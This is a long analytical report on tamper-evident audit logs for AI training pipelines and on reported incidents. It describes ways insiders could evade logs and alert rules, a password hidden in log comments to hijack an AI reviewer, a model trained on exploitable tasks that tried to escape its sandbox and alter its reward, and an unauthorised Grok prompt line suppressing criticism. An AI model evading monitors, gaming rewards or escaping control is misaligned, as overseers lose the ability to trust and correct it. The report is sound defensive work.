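The default logs are more useful for detecting interference with the logging itself. On AWS, stopping a trail is a management event. On Google Cloud, the setting for Data Access logs is part of the permissions policy, and the Admin Activity logs record changes to permissions. An administrator who turned data logging off at 02:09 and on again at 02:20 should therefore leave two entries in a record that nobody at the company can edit. A reviewer wouldn't know what happened in those eleven minutes, but would know which period to investigate and which administrator to ask about it.

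### Digests that the customer cannot sign

CloudTrail delivers log files about every five minutes, although AWS doesn't guarantee the timing. If the customer enables integrity validation, AWS hashes each file and sends an hourly digest. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest contains the names and hashes of the past hour's log files, along with the previous digest's hash and signature, so the digests form a hash chain. AWS signs each digest with a private key that the customer doesn't hold.

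Suppose the engineer gains control of the bucket and rewrites the log file that covers 02:10. The file no longer matches the hash AWS took at delivery, so the check fails. If the engineer also deletes the digest, the next digest still refers to it. AWS sends a digest even for hours with no activity, so a missing one is noticeable.

AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* warns that enabling validation only delivers the digests, and the customer has to run a separate command to check the log files. AWS notes that this command checks only the files that a digest lists. An insider who wanted to blame Engineer 31 could add a forged log file to the bucket, and the command would not check it. A reviewer who opened the forged file might believe it. AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* says the feature is on by default for new trails created in the web console, but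 people who create trails from the command line have to add an option.

Switching validation off also breaks the chain. In AWS's example, a customer disables it on 2 January and re-enables it on 10 January. No digest covers the log files from those eight days, so an insider could rewrite them freely. The first digest after the restart has no link to an earlier one. A reviewer should treat every such digest as an incident until somebody explains it. Some breaks will be innocent, because a mistake in the bucket's permissions can delay or block digests.

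All of this relies on AWS being independent of the developer. A developer that runs its own data centres would have to sign its own digests, so it would need outside witnesses to get the same protection.

### Write-once storage with and without an override

A digest can show that a log file is missing but can't restore it. Write-once storage, such as AWS's Object Lock, keeps the file. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, only users with a special permission can delete a locked file before its retention period ends. The request must include an instruction to bypass the lock, but AWS's web console adds it automatically, so an administrator with the permission only has to click "delete".

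In compliance mode, nobody can delete the file early or shorten its retention period, not even the root user, who has full control of the AWS account. The only way to remove the file early is to delete the entire account.

Compliance mode is clearly the better choice for an audit log, but it leaves some openings:

- **The lock protects one version of a file.** An insider can upload an altered log under the same name, and anyone who opens the file by name will get the altered version. An ordinary delete request also appears to succeed, because S3 puts a deletion marker on top of the locked version. The original survives in both cases, but a reviewer has to know to look for it.
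- **A file's own settings override the bucket's default.** In a bucket with a ten-year default, an insider who controls the program that writes the log could give new files a retention period of one day. The developer can prevent this by setting a minimum period in the bucket's policy.
- **Somebody can close the account.** The log should therefore be in an account that nobody on the pipeline team can close.

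AWS also offers legal holds, which lock a file until someone with the right permission removes the hold. They can do so at any time, so a hold is weak protection against the people who manage storage. AWS suggests having the legal team manage holds and the IT team manage storage, so that deleting a locked file requires two people to cooperate.

Google Cloud keeps Admin Activity logs for 400 days in a bucket that the customer can't delete or reconfigure, according to *Store log entries*. Data Access logs, which would contain the 02:10 edit, last 30 days by default, but administrators can change this to anything from 1 to 3,650 days.

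According to Google Cloud's *Configure log buckets*, when somebody shortens a log bucket's retention period, entries older than the new limit are hidden, and Google deletes them seven days later. Extending the period within those seven days restores them. A deleted log bucket can also be recovered for seven days. A reviewer who checks the retention settings every month could easily notice a change too late to recover the logs.

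Locking the bucket prevents both tricks. An administrator has to lock it from the command line or by writing a program, because Google's web console can't lock buckets. Google also recommends putting a lien, which blocks deletion, on the project that contains a locked bucket, since somebody could otherwise delete the whole project.

### Separate administrators and second signatures

These products let a developer divide the five powers but don't require it. NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that also specifies what an audit record must contain, is more explicit. Its control AU-9 requires an organisation to protect its logs and logging tools against unauthorised access, modification and deletion. Several enhancements add detail:

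| Enhancement | What it requires | Power it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| AU-9(2) | Copies of the log on a physically separate system | Deleting |
| AU-9(4) | Only a chosen subset of privileged users may manage logging | Changing capture and retention |
| AU-9(5) | Two people must approve the movement or deletion of chosen records | Deleting |
| AU-9(6) | Chosen privileged users get read-only access | Everything except reading |

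AU-9(4) exists because the log also records what administrators do. Administrators who can manage the log can stop it from recording their actions or edit what it has recorded. For AU-9(5), NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

NIST also publishes baselines, which are sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high importance. The moderate baseline includes AU-9(4), and the high baseline adds separate storage and cryptographic protection. No baseline includes dual authorisation or read-only access, so an organisation could meet the high baseline even if one log administrator could delete entries alone.

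Dual authorisation seems worth having for deletions from a training log, because developers should rarely need to delete entries early. AWS suggests protecting digest files with a similar S3 feature, MFA Delete, which requires a code from a separate device. This involves a second person only if the developer gives the device to someone other than the administrator who has the password.

US federal agencies must follow SP 800-53, but private AI developers can generally choose whether to. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that NIST write voluntary security frameworks specifically for AI that cover a system's entire development.

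### The choice that US brokers have

Financial regulators have faced the same choice between preventing changes and recording them. For about 25 years, Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required brokers to keep electronic records in storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since a 2022 amendment, brokers can instead keep a complete audit trail, which must record every modification and deletion with its time and, where applicable, the person responsible. The trail must also contain enough information to re-create the original record.

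Both options are useful in a training pipeline. Engineers change datasets constantly, so keeping the working copy in write-once storage would interfere with their work. A version history would satisfy the audit-trail option if it recorded who made each change and let anyone rebuild an earlier version.

If insiders could edit the log of pipeline changes, the developer would need a second log to record those edits, and then a third to protect the second. At some point the developer needs a record that insiders can't alter, which means write-once storage or an outside anchor.

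The SEC rule also requires that a senior officer of the firm, or an outside party, have access to the records and commit to providing them to regulators if the firm fails to. An AI developer could similarly give an outside auditor permanent read access, so that investigators wouldn't have to get the log from the managers they were investigating.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, which include those used for hiring and credit scoring and those that serve as safety components in some regulated products. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially data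 protection law, can change the period.

These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them from the original dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

These articles probably do not cover changes to training. Article 12 covers events that the system records while it operates, and the 02:10 edit happened in a storage service before the finished system existed. A lawyer could argue that training changes are covered because Article 12 requires logging events that help identify a "substantial modification" of the system. But the Act defines this as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service, which excludes everything before the first release.

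The Act lists the minimum contents of a log for one use, remote biometric identification. The list covers the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result, but it includes nothing about training.

The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to describe its training data and methods in technical documentation, and to keep that documentation for ten years. Providers of general-purpose models must document their training too. But providers write these descriptions themselves, and they can truthfully summarize a dataset of 40,200 records without saying when the last 200 were added or who added them.

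### Counting back from the day of discovery

The right retention period depends on how late somebody might first suspect a change:

`retention = time from change to release + time from release to suspicion + time to investigate`

Suppose an insider changes the data at the end of month 9 of a project, the developer releases the model at the end of month 12, and suspicion arises two years later. If the investigation takes six months, the log entry for the change must last 3 + 24 + 6 = 33 months, or about 1,000 days. The table compares this with existing retention periods, as if each applied to that entry. The GitHub figures come from its documentation as of 2025.

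| Record | Retention period | When the entry expires |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, Git events such as pushes of new code | 7 days | 12 weeks before release |
| Google Cloud, Data Access logs | 30 days by default | 2 months before release |
| AWS, event history | 90 days | Around the day of release |
| GitHub, most other audit events | 180 days | 3 months after release |
| EU AI Act, minimum for operating logs | 6 months | 3 months after release |
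| Google Cloud, Admin Activity logs | 400 days | 10 months after release |
| SEC, shorter of the two main periods for brokers | 3 years | 33 months after release |

If no one suspects a change for two years, only the SEC's retention period is long enough to preserve the entry. The two-year delay is an assumption, since there is little evidence about how long hidden changes to AI models go unnoticed. If someone became suspicious nine months after release, as in Banerjee and Aarne's fictional attack, the 400-day log would still have the entry, but investigators would have only about five weeks to copy it before it was deleted.

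Git, the version-control system underneath the code-hosting service GitHub, links its history by hashes, so it is open to the recomputation attack. Anyone with permission to overwrite a shared history can replace it with a consistent false one. GitHub keeps the audit entry naming the person who pushed the replacement for only seven days.

Some experiment trackers keep records with no expiry date but let users delete them. In MLflow, a popular open-source tracker, a user can delete a run, and a clean-up command can then remove it permanently. A basic installation doesn't require users to log in.

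A fixed retention period is awkward for training logs because nobody knows, when the logger writes an entry, how long the model will stay in use. *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (AWS, September 2026) announced a feature that suits this case. The customer places an event hold on a file and chooses a duration, such as three years. The file stays locked during the hold and for three years after somebody releases it.

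A developer could place such a hold on every log file connected with a model and release the hold when retiring the model. If an insider released it on the night of the edit, the file would still be locked for three years, whereas removing a legal hold ends its protection at once. Shortening the duration doesn't bring the current expiry date forward, and the developer can also set a minimum expiry date.

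The retention period should probably start even later than the model's own retirement. Developers reuse datasets and train new models on text that older models generated. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each synthetic sample, so that if a model later turns out to be compromised, the developer can find everything it contributed to its successors. This works only if the developer keeps the entries until the last of those successors retires.

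### Copies for a later audit

Investigators use log entries to work out which data to examine, so somebody has to keep the data and checkpoints too. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique for detecting some kinds of poisoned data, including data made for subliminal learning. If the developer keeps the dataset, researchers can check it again when better detection methods exist.

Investigators working two years after release would also have an advantage over the original reviewers, because they would start from a known behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne say that finding the training samples behind a known bad behaviour is an open problem. They consider it more tractable than filtering out every kind of poison, since the range of catastrophic behaviours may be small.

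They recommend saving snapshots of the model during training and keeping several copies of the training data in different geographical locations, to protect against both accidents and targeted attacks. Separate locations don't protect against an administrator who can log in to all of them. Given their concern about executives, there is a good case for keeping at least one copy outside the company, where neither its administrators nor its managers can delete it.

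*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* discusses a lighter arrangement as one of the rules that the United States, China and others might agree on. Developers would give an independent body cryptographic commitments to all their checkpoints and the training data used between them, without revealing either. A commitment can be as small as a hash, so the body could recognise an original checkpoint but couldn't recover one that the developer had deleted.

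An encrypted copy would solve this. The outsider would store the encrypted files, and the developer would hold the key. To stop the developer from destroying the key, the parties could split it into three shares, any two of which could rebuild it, and give one each to the developer, the auditor and a third organisation. Twenty snapshots of a trillion-parameter model's weights, at 2 terabytes each, would take 40 terabytes, which fits on a few disks.

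The main objection is the risk of theft. A developer that treats its weights as its most valuable secret won't like having even an encrypted copy in someone else's building, and anyone who obtained two of the shares could decrypt it. Storing only a few post-training snapshots there, along with the post-training data, would limit the exposure and still cover the stage that insiders can most easily alter.

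### The costs of wide reading and long retention

A pipeline log also records how people work. Google's audit entries normally include the user's email address and, when the user connects from the internet, a public IP address, which can reveal roughly where they are. Ten years of entries would show when an engineer worked at night and from where. Managers could use this to compare employees or look for a reason to dismiss one.

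The entries also contain trade secrets. Dataset names, sampling weights and job settings together reveal much of how a model was trained, including which experiments failed, so one leaked export could give a competitor years of results.

Giving many people read access to a log can also help an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their data filters secret for this reason, and the rules that trigger alerts on a log should be secret too. An engineer who knows that edits of more than 500 records trigger a review can avoid it by adding only 200. Banerjee and Aarne would also split knowledge of the filters among several teams, though they acknowledge that this reduces productivity and concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system. Those people are also insiders who could tamper with the pipeline.

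Developers can reduce all three drawbacks by limiting which parts of the log each person can read. Google Cloud lets administrators restrict access to particular fields and create views that show only some of a log's entries. A dataset's maintainer could see every change to that dataset, while central reviewers could see all changes with names hidden, and would have to give a reason to see a name. Only the reviewers would see the alert rules. The system should also record who reads the log, since reviewers may want to ask an engineer why they keep looking up their own entries.

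When reading is limited in this way, old entries do little harm to staff, and purging them early would mostly help people with something to hide. A developer worried about privacy should therefore restrict access before considering a shorter retention period.

### Erasing a name without breaking the chain

Sometimes a company will have to remove personal data anyway, for example because it no longer has a legal reason to keep a former employee's name. Deleting the name from entry 4 would change the entry's hash and make the log look tampered with. The logger can avoid this by encrypting the name before it hashes the entry:

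```
actor_4 = Encrypt(key_17, "Engineer 17")
h_4     = H(time_4, action_4, object_4, actor_4, h_3)
```

To erase the name, the company destroys every copy of key_17. The encrypted field stays in the log, so h_4 doesn't change and the chain still verifies. A reviewer can still see that somebody added 200 records at 02:10, but can no longer decrypt the name. The logger must also encrypt every other field that identifies the person, such as the access key and the laptop name. With a separate key for each person and year, the company could make these fields unreadable in old entries while keeping them readable in recent ones.

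The order of the two steps is essential. CloudTrail's digests contain hashes of each log file's readable text, and trails created in the web console encrypt the stored files by default with a key from AWS's key service. If that key is lost, nobody can read the files or check them against the digests.

Anyone who can destroy a log's encryption key can also, in effect, delete the log. Compliance mode would preserve an encrypted log file for ten years, but an insider could make it useless much sooner by destroying the only key. Google Cloud lets customers manage the encryption keys for their logs, which gives this power to whoever manages the keys. A developer should require two people to approve destroying a key, and should not allow it until the retention period ends. Giving an outside auditor a copy of the key would protect against an insider who got past both rules, but the company then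 couldn't claim to have erased a name until the auditor had destroyed the copy too.

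## What AI developers say they record and how they review it

Cloud providers' manuals show how a developer could record pipeline changes and protect the records. It is much harder to find out what AI developers actually do, because most of the evidence is their own statements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the outcome of one check on its training data and a plan for keeping central records.

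### Anthropic's plan for central records

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates, Anthropic (2026) aims to establish "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" by 1 January 2027. AI would analyse these records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, a term Anthropic applies to both its staff and its own AI systems. One stated purpose is to ensure that no person or AI model has manipulated training.

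The goal was still on the roadmap on 19 October 2026. By then, Anthropic had posted twelve dated updates in which it reported other goals as completed, changed or retired, but none mentioned progress on this one. With less than eleven weeks to go, outsiders couldn't tell how much of the record existed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes the same plan and adds that AI would look for training data or processes that conflict with the company's constitution, a public document on how Claude should behave. Anthropic calls its roadmap goals "not hard commitments", but promises to grade its progress openly. It links the plan to the point when AI could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. In the roadmap, Anthropic treats automation on roughly that scale as plausible from early 2027.

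Anthropic doesn't define which activities are critical in either description. The 02:10 data edit in the running example should count, but a company could decide that only job launches do. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the records will be tamper-evident, how long it will keep them or who could purge them. Centralising the records makes them easier to search, but it could let one administrator alter all of them. Some of these details may be in the unredacted roadmap, which goes to full-time employees and the board. Anthropic redacts the public version to avoid helping attackers.

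The policy also includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic thinks companies will probably need controls or monitoring that restrict even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. It says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. This reservation is significant because executives can easily override ordinary controls.

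Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. This category seems to include secret loyalties. The report has less than a page on this claim and about twelve pages on the claim that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed.

### A sampled check that found nothing new

Anthropic's roadmap used to include a promise about training data. According to the company's *Previous goals* (2026), it promised in February to run an oversight process that would check a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for egregious conflicts with the constitution that Claude itself could detect. Anthropic also promised to describe the process in its Risk Reports.

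Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. It wrote that the process had found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, so it no longer runs the process routinely. A recent re-run on a sample of training data also flagged nothing.

This is weak evidence about insider tampering, because the check tested whether the data conformed to the constitution, and a record can conform even if somebody added it without approval. Two hundred answers that each slightly favour one company's products might pass individually. Harmless-looking data made for subliminal learning would probably pass too.

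The sample's size also matters, and Anthropic's update doesn't give it. A random 1% sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one of the engineer's 200 records, while a 0.1% sample would have only an 18% chance.

According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026), Anthropic froze changes to its production reinforcement-learning environments for about a month in April 2026. These environments are collections of tasks with automatic scoring. A full review found problems in more than 10% of them, including broken tasks, wrong settings and scoring that a model could exploit. With a reliable change log, later reviews could start with the changes made since April, and the company might not need another month-long freeze.

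Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had exploited the scoring or could have. In simulations, the trained model tried to escape its sandbox, attack internal systems and alter its own reward function. It had not shown comparable behaviour before this training. An insider who loosened enough scoring scripts could therefore change a model's behaviour without adding any training data, so a pipeline log should cover scoring code as well as data.

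Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic had its Claude Mythos 5 model review part of the August Risk Report, with access to source code, confidential documents and many internal messages. In a 24-minute review, the model judged the section broadly honest but one passage more reassuring than the facts supported, because a data-exclusion mechanism mentioned there had repeatedly failed for a collection of alignment research. Comparing the files each job was supposed to use with those it actually read could catch such failures.

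### What other developers have promised

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, mentions that OpenAI has promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. It adds that OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and Nvidia signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations.

Neither the promise nor the signatures establish whether a company logs changes to its training data. A company can log every edit without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show that it keeps no logs.

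### What researchers want developers to log

Besides a record of every transformation of the data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend two narrower logs. The first would cover changes to data filters, the programs that remove poisoned or otherwise unwanted training data. An insider could replace a filter with a less accurate one, or sabotage its development, and then add poisoned records that the filter would miss. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise each filter update and a log to document every change.

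They also suggest planting known-malicious samples that the filters should catch. If these canaries get through, somebody may have tampered with a filter, and the log would help investigators find the change responsible.

The second log would cover deployment, documenting who approved a model's release, what testing was done and how the model was meant to behave. An independent party would also verify that the deployed model matches an authorised checkpoint. The record of intended behaviour seems particularly useful because, if the model later turned out to favour one politician, the company couldn't easily claim it had always intended this.

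Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their security measures would slow engineers down and that this discourages companies from adopting them.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, describes three levels of protection against secret loyalties:

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
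| Audit the trained model for hidden behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevent anyone from swapping the weights or prompt of a widely deployed model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Track all training data in a tamper-proof way | Yes | No | No |

Plan A differs from Plan B only in the record of training data. The record is meant to stop an attacker from inserting untracked data. The company could then filter the recorded data before training or save it to guide audits of the finished model.

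The note's author expects that Plan B will eventually be insufficient, but thinks it more likely than not that companies will have adopted Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI will have accelerated the engineering work. Relying on this seems risky, because a developer cannot later log edits that it failed to record. The author accepts that companies may need to start building the infrastructure well in advance.

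The author only suspects that frontier companies are currently at Plan C. If so, an insider could still swap in a model trained elsewhere, and even a perfect log of training data would not prevent that.

The note dates from January 2026, and at least one company has since reported progress. Anthropic says it has built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. During development, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one rare, harmless fault. If the prototype works as described and Anthropic extends it to all deployed models, it would provide much of what separates Plan B from Plan C. The planned central records would bring the company close to Plan A only if they covered all training data and insiders couldn't alter them.

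### Reading fifty thousand events a day

A log of every change may hold more entries than people will ever read, though AI could read them instead.

Suppose a pipeline produces 50,000 events a day and an automatic check wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Reviewing those 50 false alarms at ten minutes each would take a little over eight hours a day, including weekends, which a large developer can staff.

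Keeping the reviewers alert is harder. If insiders made ten malicious edits in a year and the check flagged eight of them, only about one alert in 2,300 would be real. A reviewer handling all the alerts would see a real one every six or seven weeks, dismiss the rest, and could easily start closing alerts without reading them. Cloudflare left some of its certificate alerts switched off because they were so noisy.

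Random sampling does not solve the problem. If reviewers read 5% of entries, the chance that they see at least one of the ten malicious edits is

`1 - 0.95^10 = 0.40`

so there is a 60% chance that they miss all ten. They would also have to read 2,500 entries a day, which takes almost 42 hours at one minute each. Seeing an edit isn't the same as recognising it, either. If reviewers recognise half of the malicious edits they read, the chance of catching any falls to 22%. For a 90% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, they would need to read about a fifth of the log.

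An insider who knows the alert rules still can't predict which entries a random draw will select, so a small random sample is worth keeping alongside the alerts.

Choosing which entries to read helps more than reading more of them. Most events on a busy cluster are automatic, such as backups and scheduled tests. If only 500 of the 50,000 are changes that people or AI agents made to post-training data, settings, filters or scoring code, one person could look at all 500 in about eight hours. That person would be certain to see the three night-time entries, whereas a 5% random sample would have a 14% chance of including at least one of them. Exact checks, such as comparing a job's data with its approval, could run on every event without taking any of the reviewers' time.

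### AI as the first reader

AI can handle the volume. At 2 kB each, 50,000 entries a day come to 100 MB, or roughly 25 million tokens. Reading them all would cost $125 a day at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, and opening the datasets behind the entries would cost more.

Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to identify four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026). A pipeline log with 50,000 entries a day would take about 26 years to reach that number.

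A second search gives some idea of how AI review reduces the work for people. From May 2025, an internal setting disabled a filter against biological-weapons content on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. Clubic reports that the same setting also turned off the logging of the filter's alerts, and that the gap lasted eleven months and affected about 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic discovered this, it had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, go through all of them:

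| Stage | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Read by Claude Sonnet 5 | About 133 million |
| Flagged | 1,197 |
| Flagged, but from Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Flagged, from others, but generated by deliberate safety tests | 378 |
| Left for people to review | 62 |

People read the 62 and a sample of 30 from the safety tests. They found no clearly malicious use, only a handful of conversations that might have both harmless and harmful applications.

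The model flagged about nine exchanges per million, far below the 0.1% in the example above. Reviewing the flagged exchanges shows how many were false alarms, but not how many harmful exchanges the model missed. The episode also shows the risk of keeping only alerts. The alert log was empty for eleven months without anyone noticing, and Anthropic could repeat the review only because it still had the exchanges.

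Anthropic also monitors the AI agents that work inside the company. ai.rud.is (2026), a blog post on the August Risk Report, describes a first monitor that covers roughly half of the agents' tokens. A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's steps) to researchers each week. If a pipeline log recorded 50,000 events a day, the two stages together could flag at most one event in 7,000 to keep alerts to 50 a week.

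Anthropic admits that this monitoring misses some agent activity and that there are simple ways to disable it. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. These figures describe the monitoring of AI agents, so they aren't evidence that Anthropic could spot a human engineer's malicious edit.

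An AI that reads the logs can also become a target. Forethought describes an attack in which an insider trains a model to drop its safeguards when given a password, then uses the password to hijack the models that would have reported the attack. Log entries often have free-text fields, so the insider could write the password in a comment on the 02:10 edit, followed by an instruction to mark the entry as routine.

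A reader from a different developer would be much less likely to have the same hidden password. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government employees have AI systems from several companies check each other's work, and AI developers could do the same with their logs. A developer that doesn't want to send a confidential log to a competitor could run a publicly downloadable model on its own machines.

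A security team could estimate how often the AI reader misses suspicious edits by adding 20 fake ones, called canaries, to a test copy of the log and counting how many it flags. If it flags all 20, its detection rate for such edits is probably at least 86%, because a reader with a lower rate would flag all 20 less than 5% of the time. The result applies only to edits like the ones the team invented, and a real insider would try to do something different.

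### What outside evaluators have received

Anthropic's policy calls for a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company followed its main procedural commitments. The review doesn't cover substantive outcomes, so it could confirm that Anthropic published its roadmap but not that the central records work. Anthropic also promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and to let staff report violations anonymously. The company would therefore find it hard to hide that a public claim about the records was false, though outsiders still couldn't check the claim themselves.

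METR's access at Anthropic grew considerably during 2026. Early in the year, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later reviewed the misalignment section of the August Risk Report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on the internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Reviewers who rely only on the report can check whether Anthropic's reasoning follows from the facts in it, but not whether those facts are right.

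On 15 October, Anthropic announced much wider access for six METR employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six have company hardware, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's conditions for evaluating frontier models include access to information about how the models were trained and how their safeguards work. Anthropic staff may talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk.

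NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | Narrow investigations, currently of the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require some redactions |
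| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Under the new terms, Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but it can't veto METR's findings. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

Whether the six can read records of dataset edits probably depends on whether Anthropic's risk assessment teams can. The six still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The exclusions for customer data and model architecture could limit what they can read in a pipeline log, since user feedback is one source of post-training data and a job's settings file may reveal a model's architecture.

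The terms of outside review are still in dispute. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The companies also choose their own evaluators. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. These would be valuable because a log can't record a manager's spoken order to approve a change.

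Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that a team this small can't audit a frontier lab and that some material will go unreviewed. He is clearly right that some entries in a pipeline log would go unreviewed. If all six people each read one entry a minute for eight hours a day, they would get through 2,880 entries a day, less than 6% of 50,000, and would have no time for anything else.

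The evaluators would make better use of their time by testing the log. They could pick 20 dataset versions at random from storage and ask for the log entry recording each one's creation. They could ask an engineer to make a harmless edit without approval, then check whether an entry and an alert appear. They could also keep a log head and, three months later, ask for proof that entries have only been added since. The edit test would work even if the evaluators never saw the contents of a dataset, and METR could publish the results of all three tests without Anthropic's permission.

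## Case reports of unauthorised AI changes and of insiders who removed logs

There are a few reported cases of insiders changing an AI system without approval. The best known are two changes to the instructions of the chatbot Grok in 2025 and the alleged sabotage of training runs at ByteDance in 2024. In both Grok cases, users pointed out the problem before the company said anything. Two American criminal cases from outside AI also involve the logs themselves. One insider altered the log retention settings and another allegedly asked how to clear logs, but investigators still identified both men.

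### One line in Grok's prompt

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and answers questions on his social network X. Like most chatbots, it runs with a system prompt, a text that the developer places before each conversation to tell the model how to behave. Anyone who can edit this text can almost immediately change the answers that all users get, without changing the model's weights.

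In February 2025, users found a new line in Grok's prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and said the company reverted it as soon as people pointed it out. Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed the change without asking for confirmation. He did not name the employee, but said they had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture", and that Musk was not involved.

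Babuschkin was partly right to argue that the system was working as it should, because xAI let users read the prompt. Users did catch the line quickly, but a single employee had been able to change what Grok told everyone, so approval by a second person was either missing or easy to skip. In an audit log, the change would have looked much like the 02:10 edit in the running example, with a name, a time and an empty approval field. An alert on that field could have reached xAI before any user saw the line.

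Everything the public knows about the employee's motive comes from xAI. A log could have confirmed which account made the change and when, but it couldn't have ruled out that somebody more senior had asked for it in a conversation.

### An unauthorised change at about 3:15 in the morning

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about a streaming service's name, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Users posted examples, and CNBC reproduced the behaviour. The replies stopped within a few hours. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining what had happened.

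In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI attributed the replies to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt at about 3:15 AM PST on 14 May, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said somebody had circumvented its code review process for prompt changes. It didn't name anyone, publish the wording of the change or say what had happened to the staff involved. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI also didn't explain how an unauthorised person could have had such extensive access without anyone noticing at first.

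The time xAI gave, 3:15 PST, is the detail most like a log entry, but it is ambiguous. California was on daylight time in May, so 3:15 PST would have been 4:15 local time at xAI's offices there. If xAI meant local time, the change happened at 10:15 UTC, and if it meant PST literally, at 11:15 UTC. An investigator who compares the change with logins or door records needs to know which is correct. A log that records every event in UTC avoids this problem. The time may not have come from a log of prompt changes, since xAI could have estimated it from the first strange reply.

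"Circumvented" is vague too, since it could mean that someone had direct write access to the live prompt, got a careless approval or used an emergency route. xAI promised additional checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, which suggests direct access, but this is a guess. xAI also set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, but users were already looking at those answers, and the team would not be monitoring who changed the prompt.

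Platformer reports that someone then deleted many of the replies. xAI may have had a good reason to take down false and inflammatory posts, but outsiders had to rely on other people's screenshots to work out when the behaviour began. VentureBeat quotes a Grok reply that attributed the behaviour to "some rogue employee", but this isn't evidence of who edited the prompt, because a chatbot has no information about that unless someone supplies it.

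Both incidents involved changes to the prompt rather than to training, so they are a poor guide to how quickly anyone would notice a training change. A new prompt takes effect immediately. If the same person had instead added slanted examples to the preference data, users would have seen no effect until xAI trained and released a new model, perhaps months later.

### What readers can check on GitHub

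After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub and invited the public to review every change. According to its GitHub page, the repository, grok-prompts, holds the prompts for xAI's chat assistant and the Grok bot on X.

Readers can compare the latest published text line by line with earlier versions and see when each one appeared. If an employee put February's instruction through this repository, thousands of people could read it, and at least one would probably object. The repository is a cheap and useful detective control for changes made through it.

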